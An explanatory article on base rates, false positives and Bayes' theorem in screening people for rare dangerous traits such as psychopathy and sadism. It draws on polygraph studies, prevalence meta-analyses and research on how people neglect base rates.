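# Base rates and false positives in screening for rare dangerous traits

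## What is being screened for, and how is a test's accuracy described?

Screening for a dangerous trait means testing a whole group of people, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few who are not. Employers, armies and security services screen people with interviews, questionnaires, background checks and polygraphs. Any such test clears some people who have the trait (misses) and flags some who do not (false positives). How likely a flagged person is to have the trait depends on both the test and the base rate, which is the share of the people screened who have the trait.

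Suppose a government has to fill a post with great destructive power, such as commanding a nuclear arsenal or running a laboratory that stores lethal viruses. One candidate has a good record and strong references. She takes a personality test that psychologists have carefully checked against independent evidence, and the test flags her as dangerous. The selection panel asks a psychologist how likely the result is to be right. To answer, the psychologist needs to know what the test detects and what its accuracy figures mean.

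### The trait

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) looked for personality traits that Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to have shared. They settled on the "Dark Tetrad", four traits that psychologists had already studied at length. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Sadism is pleasure in the suffering of others. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they show clear signs of very high levels of at least some of these traits.

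"Highly elevated" matters because, on this view, the traits lie on a continuum. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few enjoy watching torture. Most of the evidence favours this view. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, pooled 317 findings on whether psychological differences are matters of degree or divide people into separate types. Findings for degree outnumbered findings for types by five to one. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, interpreted the research on psychopathy the same way. "Has the trait" is therefore shorthand for "lies above a chosen line". *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* points out that if a trait is continuous, the criteria for dividing people into two groups have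 to come from outside the diagnosis.

The four traits overlap considerably, as Althaus and Baumann note, but a person can be high in one without being high in another. The link between psychopathy and sadism in particular looks modest. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.24 between the two, so differences in one account for about 6% of the differences in the other. The traits also predict different behavior. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, sadism is the only one of the four that independently predicts a willingness to work in order to hurt innocent people, while psychopathy alone predicts cheating when the risk is high. The panel would thus learn rather little from a flag for psychopathy about whether the candidate is cruel.

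Psychopathy has the best-established instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads the files, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off, the score at or above which a person counts as a psychopath, is 30. This is a convention that not everyone follows. *Few Differences in the Externalizing and Criminal History of Young Violent Offenders* mentions a proposal to use 25 for European prisoners. Among the 262 offenders with complete scores in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 4.2% reached 30, while 15.2% reached 25.

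The checklist is poorly suited to the panel's candidate. Hare developed it in prisons, and five of its items concern poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked release and the variety of a person's crimes. If a rater scores all five at zero, the candidate can reach 30 only with full marks on the other fifteen. Althaus and Baumann suspect that cruel, manipulative people are more dangerous if they control their impulses, yet impulsiveness raises the score on most measures of psychopathy. Short questionnaires exist for all four traits, but a validation study of one, the Polish *Short Dark Tetrad*, recommends it for research and reports that its Machiavellianism scale is only marginally reliable. For now, a well-validated test of malevolence for senior appointments is an assumption made for the sake of argument.

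### Having the trait, having done harm, and going to do harm

A person can have a dangerous trait and never have harmed anyone, and people without the trait can also do serious harm. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose work in the 1940s shaped Hare's, insisted that both points hold for psychopathy and crime. The young offenders support the second point, since all of them had committed violent offences and about 96% scored below the usual cut-off.

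Predicting harm is harder still, because it requires a theory of how what a test measures now leads to harmful conduct later. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, examined agencies that give polygraph tests to job applicants. These agencies ask about past conduct, such as illegal drug use, to predict a different kind of conduct, such as leaking secrets. The Council's committee found no explicit theory and no adequate evidence connecting the two.

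Nobody can say how accurate a test is without first settling what it is meant to detect. The committee found an example at the US Department of Energy, which screened staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories for espionage and sabotage. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 gave suspicious readings, then admitted to minor security lapses and were cleared. Officials described the aim as catching serious breaches, which would make all 85 false positives unless someone was hiding something worse. Examiners, however, seemed to count a confession of "pillow talk" as a success, and by that standard all 85 results were correct. But if minor lapses count, many of the people who passed were misses, because committee members heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some small infraction.

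The panel's test is meant to detect the trait, not to estimate the probability that a person with the trait would use the post to do harm.

Mental illness is not the same as malevolence. In 2006 three psychiatrists at Duke University reviewed biographies of the first 37 American presidents and concluded that 18 had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, according to Duke Today's *Old paper presidential mental health gets new attention* (2018). Depression was the most common, at 24%, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006). Diagnosis from biographies is shaky, and Duke's psychiatrists themselves warn against diagnosing from afar. Still, if the figures are roughly right, a rule against mental illness would have barred many presidents for depression. It would also have let through the people who worry Althaus and Baumann most, those with self-control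 and "otherwise decent mental health", who have no reason to see a therapist and seldom end up in court. Althaus and Baumann also note that autistic people, who tend to score lower on some forms of empathy, are no more malevolent than average.

Psychosis is modestly linked to violence. Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009), in *Schizophrenia and Violence*, found an increased risk of violence that seemed to be partly explained by substance abuse. A later study, *Factors associated with violent offenders with mental illness in forensic psychiatric evaluations*, looked at 648 people whom courts or prosecutors had sent for psychiatric evaluation. Serious mental illness did not distinguish violent from non-violent offenders, although the study had no comparison group from the general population. These findings do not concern malevolent traits. Mental illness and malevolence share some vocabulary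 because a few diagnoses, such as narcissistic and antisocial personality disorder, do describe malevolent traits. The people who receive those diagnoses are mostly those whose lives have already gone visibly wrong.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the target is fixed, a test that either flags or clears can turn out in four ways. The National Research Council illustrated them with a hypothetical test of deception, applied to 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty:

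| | Guilty | Not guilty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 4,000 (true positives) | 800 (false positives) | 4,800 |
| Test clears | 1,000 (misses) | 4,200 (true negatives) | 5,200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

For a dangerous trait, the columns would be labeled "has the trait" and "does not have the trait", and the definitions would stay the same. Several of the measures are calculated within a single column. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. The other 20% are misses, or false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the test clears, here 4,200 of 5,000, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the test flags, here 800 of 5,000, or 16%. It equals one minus the specificity.

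The panel knows that the test has flagged the candidate and wants to know what share of flagged people have the trait. That share is the positive predictive value, calculated from a single row of the table. Here it is 4,000 of 4,800, or 83%. The same information can be expressed as a false positive index, the number of people wrongly flagged for each person rightly flagged, which here is 800 divided by 4,000, or 0.2.

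Sensitivity is the percentage of guilty people who fail the test (80% in this table), while positive predictive value is the percentage of people failing the test who are guilty (83%). The two are easy to confuse, partly because both involve the same 4,000 people and the percentages are close. They are this close only because the table has equal numbers of guilty and innocent people.

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 80% divided by 16%, or 5. A person with the trait is five times as likely to be flagged as a person without it, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by five. Among the suspects, a flag raises the odds of guilt from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, which is the same 83% probability as before.

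From here on, our example test has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 16%, and a likelihood ratio of 5. We assume that the panel's candidate failed it.

This list omits the percentage of verdicts that are correct because a useless test can score well on it. If 10 of 10,000 laboratory employees are spies, a test that automatically clears everyone is right 99.9% of the time but catches no spies. An examiner can also inflate the percentage by calling difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine sets of polygraph results that the National Research Council examined, the share of cases without a verdict ranged from none to half.

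### The cut-off and the accuracy index

Most tests produce a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a yes or no. For example, doctors measure pressure inside the eye to detect glaucoma. Patients with glaucoma tend to have higher readings than people with healthy eyes, but the two groups' readings overlap, so any cut-off misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. In the committee's illustration, a cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the glaucoma cases and wrongly flags 50% of the healthy people. A higher cut-off would wrongly flag fewer healthy people but miss more patients, so moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

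The accuracy index, A, measures how far the humps overlap, which is a property of the test. A is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It ranges from 0.5, the same as a coin toss, when the humps coincide to 1 when they do not overlap at all. If both humps are bell curves of equal width with peaks d standard deviations apart, A = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Peaks 1.19 standard deviations apart give an A of 0.8, and peaks 1.81 apart give 0.9.

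The National Research Council worked out what tests of these two qualities do at different cut-offs. The last column follows by division.

| Accuracy index | Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | strict | 50% | 12% | about 4 |
| 0.8 | balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% | about 2.6 |
| 0.8 | lenient | 88% | 50% | about 1.8 |
| 0.9 | very strict | 20% | 0.4% | about 50 |
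| 0.9 | strict | 50% | 3.4% | about 15 |
| 0.9 | example test | 80% | 16% | 5 |

"Strict" here means a person needs a high score to be flagged. The example test is one setting of a test with an A of 0.9. At a stricter setting, a flagged person is more likely to have the trait, but the test misses more people who have it.

The committee called cut-offs policy choices, and found that people who ran polygraph programmes were barely aware of making these choices. Cut-offs can also shift without anyone deciding to move them. In a 1981 experiment that the committee describes, six experienced interpreters judged the same 30 polygraph charts on an eight-step scale of confidence. If all six had drawn the line between "truthful" and "deceptive" at the same step, the false positive rate would have been 27% for the most cautious interpreter and 76% for the most suspicious.

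The example test is hypothetical, but its figures are plausible. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* tested the HCR-20, a checklist for judging the risk of future violence, on institutionalised offenders with psychosis. With a cut-off at the average score, the checklist flagged 73% of those who became violent and cleared 84% of the rest, for a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval for the accuracy index runs from 0.66 to 0.92), and the target was conduct rather than a trait. The positive predictive value was 60%, compared with 83% among the suspects, although the two tests have nearly equal sensitivity and specificity. The main reason is that half of the suspects were guilty, whereas the study's figures imply that only about a quarter of the offenders became violent.

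The panel can look up its test's sensitivity and false positive rate in the validation study. To calculate the chance that this candidate is dangerous, it also needs to know how common the trait is among people who apply for such a post, which no validation study of the test can supply. The panel can then combine the three numbers using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

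## Why do most people flagged by a good test turn out to be harmless?

A test's false positive rate is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, and when a trait is rare, nearly everyone is harmless. The National Research Council applied its hypothetical test first to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and then to 10,000 employees of a national laboratory, 10 of them spies. The test is equally accurate in both groups. Among the employees, it flags 8 of the 10 spies (80%) and 1,598 of the 9,990 others (16%).

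So 1,606 employees fail the test, and 8 of them are spies. An employee who fails has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy, whereas a suspect who failed had an 83% chance of being guilty. Nothing in the test result distinguishes the 8 spies from the other 1,598 employees who fail.

The result is still informative. Before the test, any given employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Failing raises that chance to 1 in 200, and passing lowers it to about 1 in 4,200, since 2 spies remain among the 8,394 people who pass. The fivefold increase from failing is large, but the chance is still small because it started so low.

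### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The same calculation is easier in odds. The laboratory has 10 spies and 9,990 other employees, so the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. The test flags 80% of the spies and 16% of the others. Because it flags spies at five times the rate of other employees, the odds that a flagged employee is a spy are five times as high, at 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

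To see that this works for any test, let N be the number of people screened, p the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Then Np people have the trait and the test flags Nps of them. The other N(1 − p) people do not have it, and the test flags N(1 − p)f of those. Dividing the first number of flagged people by the second gives the odds that a flagged person has the trait:

odds after a flag = Nps / N(1 − p)f = [p / (1 − p)] × [s / f]

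The size of the group cancels out. The first bracket holds the odds before the test, and the second holds the likelihood ratio. The odds after a positive result therefore equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The rule applies to any kind of evidence. In *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, Pauker (2005) applied it to scientific studies, multiplying the odds that a hypothesis is true before a positive study by the study's likelihood ratio to get the odds afterward.

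Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b), so odds of 5 to 999 mean a positive predictive value of 5 / 1,004, or 0.5%. The false positive index is the inverse of these odds, 999 / 5, or about 200 people wrongly flagged for each spy correctly flagged.

The panel's candidate failed a test with a likelihood ratio of 5. How worried the panel should be depends on the base rate among people like her:

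| Base rate | Odds before the test | Odds after a flag | Positive predictive value | False positive index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 5 to 9,999 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

Even if one applicant in ten had the trait, the flagged candidate would probably be harmless. Further down the table, each tenfold fall in the base rate means about ten times as many people wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged, although the total wrongly flagged hardly changes. The National Research Council also considered a workforce of 10,000 with 20 serious security violators. The test would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 1,600 other people. This ratio, the index in the table, falls from 200 to 100 only because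 there are twice as many violators to find.

The same is true of medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes a comparison that Germany's public health institute published for rapid Covid tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When 5 people in 10,000 were infected, only 2% of those who tested positive had the virus. When 1,000 in 10,000 were infected, 81.6% did.

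The formula assumes that the test has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in the new group as in the group where they were measured, which may not be true. The Council warned that a lie detector could work better on criminal suspects than on employees. Truthful people who are very anxious about the test raise the false positive rate, and guilty people who have learned to beat it lower the sensitivity. Both problems could affect a test of malevolence given to applicants for a powerful post, who have a lot to lose and some reason to prepare. If so, the test's likelihood ratio would be lower among them than in the validation study.

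### What a stricter cut-off achieves

The laboratory could flag fewer innocent people by requiring a higher score. The Council calculated the results for three cut-offs on a test with an accuracy index of 0.9, in both groups of 10,000. The last two columns are calculated from its counts.

| Group | Cut-off | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Positive predictive value | Correct verdicts |
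|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (10 spies) | example test | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| | strict | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 97% |
| | very strict | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Suspects (5,000 guilty) | example test | 4,000 | 800 | 83% | 82% |
| | strict | 2,500 | 170 | 94% | 73% |
| | very strict | 1,000 | 19 | 98% | 60% |

Moving from the first cut-off to the third clears 1,559 more innocent employees but also lets 6 more spies pass. The false positive index drops from 200 to 68 and then to about 20. Even at the third cut-off, the strictest, 39 of the 41 people flagged are innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass.

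The Council found that the base rate affects the false positive index far more than the other two factors, the cut-off and the test's accuracy. Lowering the base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 makes the index about 1,000 times as large, while the whole range of cut-offs in the table changes it by a factor of ten. Improving the test also has a smaller effect. At a sensitivity of 50% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the accuracy index from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the false positive index from roughly 230 to 68. These figures assume that the scores of the guilty and the innocent form two bell curves of equal width. The Council chose that model for convenience and advised against taking the exact numbers literally, but it expected any realistic alternative to give results of the same order of magnitude.

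### How accurate the test would have to be

If the laboratory wants at least half of the people it flags to be spies, the odds after a flag must be at least 1 to 1. Since they start at 1 to 999, the test needs a likelihood ratio of at least 999. With a sensitivity of 80%, its false positive rate can be no higher than 80% / 999, or about 0.08%. The test could then wrongly flag at most 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, and the example test wrongly flags 200 times as many.

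If the scores again form two bell curves of equal width, a test with 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.08% would have peaks about 4 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.998. The example test's peaks are 1.81 standard deviations apart.

Improving the sensitivity would barely change the chance that a flagged employee is a spy. A test that caught all 10 spies and still flagged 16% of the innocent would have a likelihood ratio of 6.25, and that chance would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6%, because the test would add 2 spies to a flagged group that still included 1,598 innocent people. For rare traits, nearly all the possible improvement in that chance comes from lowering the false positive rate.

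When a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more people without it than with it. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the condition and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people. About 9% of those who test positive therefore have the condition.

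Malevolent traits are also hard to screen for because they are matters of degree. Suppose the 10 most callous of the 10,000 employees count as having the trait. The next 10 are only slightly less callous, but a test that wrongly flagged just those 10 would exceed its allowance of 8 false positives. No questionnaire or interview is precise enough to separate the two groups reliably. Flagging the next 10 is arguably hardly a mistake, but most of the example test's 1,598 false positives must be far below the cutoff.

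### Being right most of the time

In the table of cut-offs, the very strict test gives the correct verdict on 99.5% of employees but misses 8 of the 10 spies. It scores so high because 9,951 of its 9,953 correct verdicts are on innocent people. Among the suspects, half of whom are guilty, the order of the scores is reversed, and the very strict cut-off has the lowest, 60%, because it misses most of the guilty. The percentage of correct verdicts therefore reflects the mix of people tested more than the quality of the test.

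In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed clinicians who used test scores to help decide how to classify and treat patients. They pointed out that a clinician can often make very accurate statements without any test, just by knowing how common each condition is. They called a test "efficient" only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. For the great majority of tests in the clinical literature, they found it difficult or impossible to tell whether this was so, partly because researchers almost never reported the base rates.

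If the laboratory's managers clear everyone, they make 10 errors, one for each spy they miss. If they use a test, each spy it flags removes an error and each innocent employee it flags adds one. The test therefore reduces the total only if it flags more spies than innocent people, meaning that its positive predictive value is above one half. All three of the Council's cut-offs increase the total, to 1,600, 345 and 47 errors, counting misses and false positives together.

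A test makes fewer errors than declaring everyone harmless only if the odds before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, exceed 1. The example test has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the odds beforehand must be better than 1 to 5, which means a base rate above 1 in 6. The group of suspects easily qualifies, since declaring all of them innocent would produce 5,000 errors and the test produces 1,800. The offenders assessed with the HCR-20 violence checklist also qualify, since 60% of those it flagged became violent. When more than half of a group has the trait, flagging everyone produces fewer errors than clearing everyone. The test improves on flagging everyone only if it is right about more than half of the people it clears.

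Making the fewest errors is a sensible aim only if all errors are about equally bad. Under Meehl and Rosen's standard, a spy who keeps his access and an innocent employee who sits through a second interview each count as one error, so a laboratory should not screen for anything rare. If a missed spy does more than 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the example test reduces total harm even though it multiplies the number of errors by 160. The standard does establish that nobody can defend a screening test for a rare trait by citing how often it is right.

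### Do people really ignore base rates?

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as its positive predictive value, which ignores the base rate. A panel that made this mistake would hear that the test flags 80% of dangerous people and conclude that its flagged candidate was 80% likely to be dangerous.

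Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made base-rate neglect a standard topic in psychology with an experiment in 1973. Participants read that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. Some were told that the 100 were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Everyone then read about Jack, a careful man with no interest in politics who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The two groups gave nearly the same answer, as if the numbers of engineers and lawyers made no difference.

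A much larger rerun found a weaker effect. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the same question about Jack. Participants who read that there were 30 engineers put the probability that he was an engineer at 52% on average, while those who read that there were 70 put it at 68%. A later wave of the survey found a similar gap, 52% against 71%.

These people did use the base rate, but they used too little of it. Whatever Jack's hobbies are worth as evidence, they are worth the same in both versions, so the odds should differ only by the ratio of the starting odds: 70/30 divided by 30/70, or about 5.4. An answer of 52% corresponds to odds of about 1.1 to 1. Multiplying by 5.4 gives about 5.9 to 1, or 86%, well above the 68% that participants gave. (Averages over many people follow the rule only approximately, but the shortfall is too large for that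 to explain.)

Psychologists disagree about why people neglect base rates. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people swap the question for an easier one. When asked how likely Jack is to be an engineer, they consider how much he resembles one, which doesn't depend on the number of engineers in the group. Others point to how the problem is presented. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reviews an account in which people fail to picture Jack as a random draw from the 100. In support of this account, neglect shrinks considerably when participants watch the draw or carry it out themselves. On either account, a selection panel would be in a worse position than participants in these experiments, because it has one candidate in front of it, with a file and a test result, and sees none of the thousands of people she might be compared with.

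Problems about medical tests come closer to the panel's situation. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the best-known one, which goes back to a study of physicians by David Eddy. In this problem, 1% of women in routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3, so a positive mammogram raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8.3:99, a probability of 7.8%.

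Doctors do badly at such questions. Hefter and colleagues cite a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer problem wrong. In their own survey, 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine answered eight problems stated in percentages and rated how sure they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, although senior doctors and specialists did better than junior ones. The average score was below zero because confident errors outweighed confident correct answers. The physicians were only 30 volunteers from two hospitals, so the survey could detect only fairly large differences between doctors and students, but the high error rates match those in earlier studies.

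### Counting people instead of quoting percentages

The mammogram problem can also be stated in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. The reader doesn't have to multiply by the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the cancer is.

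Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this idea in 1995. Their participants' answers were correct 48% of the time with counts and 22% with probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. Later experiments with other groups also found that people did better with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students got 45% right with counts and 7% with probabilities, averaged over four tasks. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports figures of 39% and 20% for managers. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of people could interpret the results of a prenatal test from counts, and almost nobody could from percentages.

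In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) tried to reconcile twenty years of this research in a meta-analysis. On average, 24% of people answered correctly when given counts, compared with 4% when given probabilities. The advantage of counts is therefore about as well established as anything in this literature, though about three quarters of people still got the problem wrong with counts.

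Pighin, Filimon and Tentori (2024) also found low accuracy in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, which reports three preregistered online studies with 2,238 participants. Every problem was stated in counts, and only 17.2%, 17.4% and 14.3% of the answers were correct. Since nobody saw percentages, we can't tell from these studies whether counts helped, but we can see that performance can be low even with counts. Participants in the second study only had to pick the right answer from a list, but they did no better than those in the first, who had to write it down.

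People do not always overreact to a positive result. In the first study, only about 9% gave the sensitivity as their answer, which would have been a common mistake if base-rate neglect were the main problem. About 18% made the opposite mistake, ignoring the test and giving the base rate alone. Another third gave answers that fitted no recognisable strategy, such as sums of numbers picked from the text. Many people do not know how to combine the base rate with the sensitivity, so they use only one of them.

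Pighin and colleagues also checked whether people get these problems wrong because they think tests are infallible. Half of the problems concerned a test result, and the other half concerned an ordinary fact that was equally strong evidence. For instance, a pregnant woman either had a positive screening result for Down syndrome or attended a support group. Participants were about equally accurate on both kinds, which counts against that explanation. The subject matter made a small difference. In the first study, participants solved 21.5% of the problems about creatures on an imaginary planet and 12.4% of medical problems with identical numbers, perhaps because people have no prior opinions about imaginary creatures.

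In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found one reason counts do not help more. Many participants converted them back into probabilities before calculating, which brought back the difficulty the counts were meant to remove. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were better with numbers.

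There are two main theories of why counts help. One is that human minds evolved to learn from events they could count, so they are poorly equipped for percentages. The other is that counts help only because they make it obvious that the women with cancer and a positive mammogram are a subset of all the women with a positive mammogram. An experiment in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* partly supports both. When participants were given probabilities, 6% of answers were correct with a text and 22% with a tree diagram, so displaying the structure helps even without counts. When they were given counts, 42% were correct with the text and 60% with the tree. Plain text with counts thus did better than a diagram with probabilities, which is hard to explain if only the visible structure matters. The simplest explanation may be that counts leave less arithmetic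 to do.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue that the dispute over formats has drawn attention away from the people who get the answer right. Training improves performance with both counts and probabilities, and people retain what they learn. A small minority solves the percentage version without help. On this view, reasoning with base rates is a learned skill, like reading an X-ray, and counts are an aid for beginners.

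All of these experiments test whether people can work out the answer themselves, and most accept only the exact figure. A selection panel does not need to meet that standard, because the psychologist can give its members the finished count. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, she can tell them that among 10,000 applicants like this one the test would flag about 1,606, of whom 8 would have the trait. Giving them only the test's sensitivity of 80% would risk the mistake that Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues make. But she needs some idea of the base rate to supply the count, and the Council assumed the figure of 1 in 1,000 for its illustration.

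## How rare are dangerous traits, and how rare are the people who would act on them?

Nobody seems to have measured how common malevolent traits are among applicants for very powerful positions. Researchers have estimated how common psychopathy is among adults in general, and there are some less reliable estimates for sadism.

### Estimates for psychopathy and sadism

In a meta-analysis, Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of psychopathy among adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people. They estimated the overall prevalence at 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%), but the figure depends heavily on the instrument. The estimate was 1.2% (0 to 3.7%) in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, and 5.4% (1.9% to 9.5%) in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

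Prevalence in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 97.4%, so the 4.5% is an average of very different numbers and may not describe any particular population. Much of the variation comes from who took part. Prevalence was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students, who made up seven of the 16 samples, and higher still in companies. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed the type of sample and the instrument together, the effect of the instrument was not quite statistically significant. The gap between 1.2% and 5.4% may therefore be partly due to differences between the people tested.

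A year later, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried to avoid the disagreement over instruments. They applied six definitions of psychopathy, including one for each of four competing theories, to 682 Spanish adults' answers to a general personality questionnaire. Most of these definitions classed a person as a clinical psychopath if roughly three quarters of the relevant traits were at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction. Between 0 and 1% of the sample qualified, depending on the definition, with a mean of 0.55%, or about four people. A looser requirement of around 60% of the traits added another 1.65% as possible cases.

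Psychology students recruited the Spanish sample from their relatives and friends, who may differ from other Spaniards, and the data were self-reported. But the low result fits earlier work. In the Spanish study, Sanz-García and colleagues averaged three community studies with similarly strict definitions and got 0.27%. The meta-analysis's 1.2% may be higher because it also includes a sample of American managers and executives.

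Sadism has had less attention. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) gives a figure of around 7% for milder, "subclinical" sadism in student samples, and notes that the true figure may be higher because people understate how much they enjoy hurting others. It also cites estimates that 2–5% of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain, which is different from malevolence. For severe sadism, *Results of a survey of forensic psychiatrists* reports an old survey of American psychiatrists who assess people for the courts. About half of the 279 who responded had at some time evaluated someone who met the criteria for sadistic personality disorder, a diagnosis that psychiatry later dropped. Among the cases that this half had seen in the past year, 4% met the criteria. If the other half had similar caseloads and saw no one who met them, the share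 across all cases was about 2%, among people who had already come to the attention of the courts.

None of these figures shows how many people are very high in several dark traits at once, which is closer to what Althaus and Baumann have in mind. We can make a rough estimate for psychopathy and sadism. The correlation of 0.24 mentioned earlier comes from studies of forensic patients. In questionnaire studies it is 0.58, according to Lobbestael and colleagues, though overlapping questions may inflate that figure. If scores on the two traits are jointly normal, these correlations imply that between 4% and 17% of the people in the top 1% for psychopathy are also in the top 1% for sadism, which is between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 600 of all people.

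### How the cut-off creates the base rate

Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 289 people chosen to resemble the American adult population. The scores were normally distributed, so how many people count as psychopaths depends on the cut-off. A cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the mean includes 6.7% of people, a cut-off at 2 includes 2.3%, and a cut-off at 3 includes 0.13%.

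Some studies fix the rate by their choice of cutoff. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* defines very high psychopathy as a score above the 95th percentile, so 5% of the reference population counts as very psychopathic regardless of what they are like. This is a sensible way to recruit participants, but it can't be used to estimate how common psychopathy is. In the Spanish study, Sanz-García and colleagues make the same criticism of a study in their meta-analysis that set the cutoff at 1.5 standard deviations and reported one of the highest rates.

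The PCL-R is different because its cut-off of 30 wasn't chosen to capture a fixed share of the population. The share of people who reach 30 is a real finding, but a different cut-off would give a very different prevalence. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reports a survey of 638 people in British households that used the PCL:SV, a 12-item screening version of the checklist. With a cut-off of 18, the usual one for psychopathy, the prevalence was 0.1%, which can hardly represent more than one or two people. With a cut-off of 13, it was 0.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. *The distribution of psychopathy among a household population* (Coid and Yang, 2008) used a cut-off of 11.3 on the same survey and found a prevalence of 3.6%.

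Coid and Yang agreed that the scores formed something close to a continuum, but they did not think their line was arbitrary. They found that social and behavioural problems rose exponentially from a score of about 11.3, and argued that this marks a transition to clinical psychopathy. That is a reason to draw the line there if the aim is to find people likely to end up in prison or compulsory care. A panel worried about a capable, self-controlled candidate has a different aim and might need a different line.

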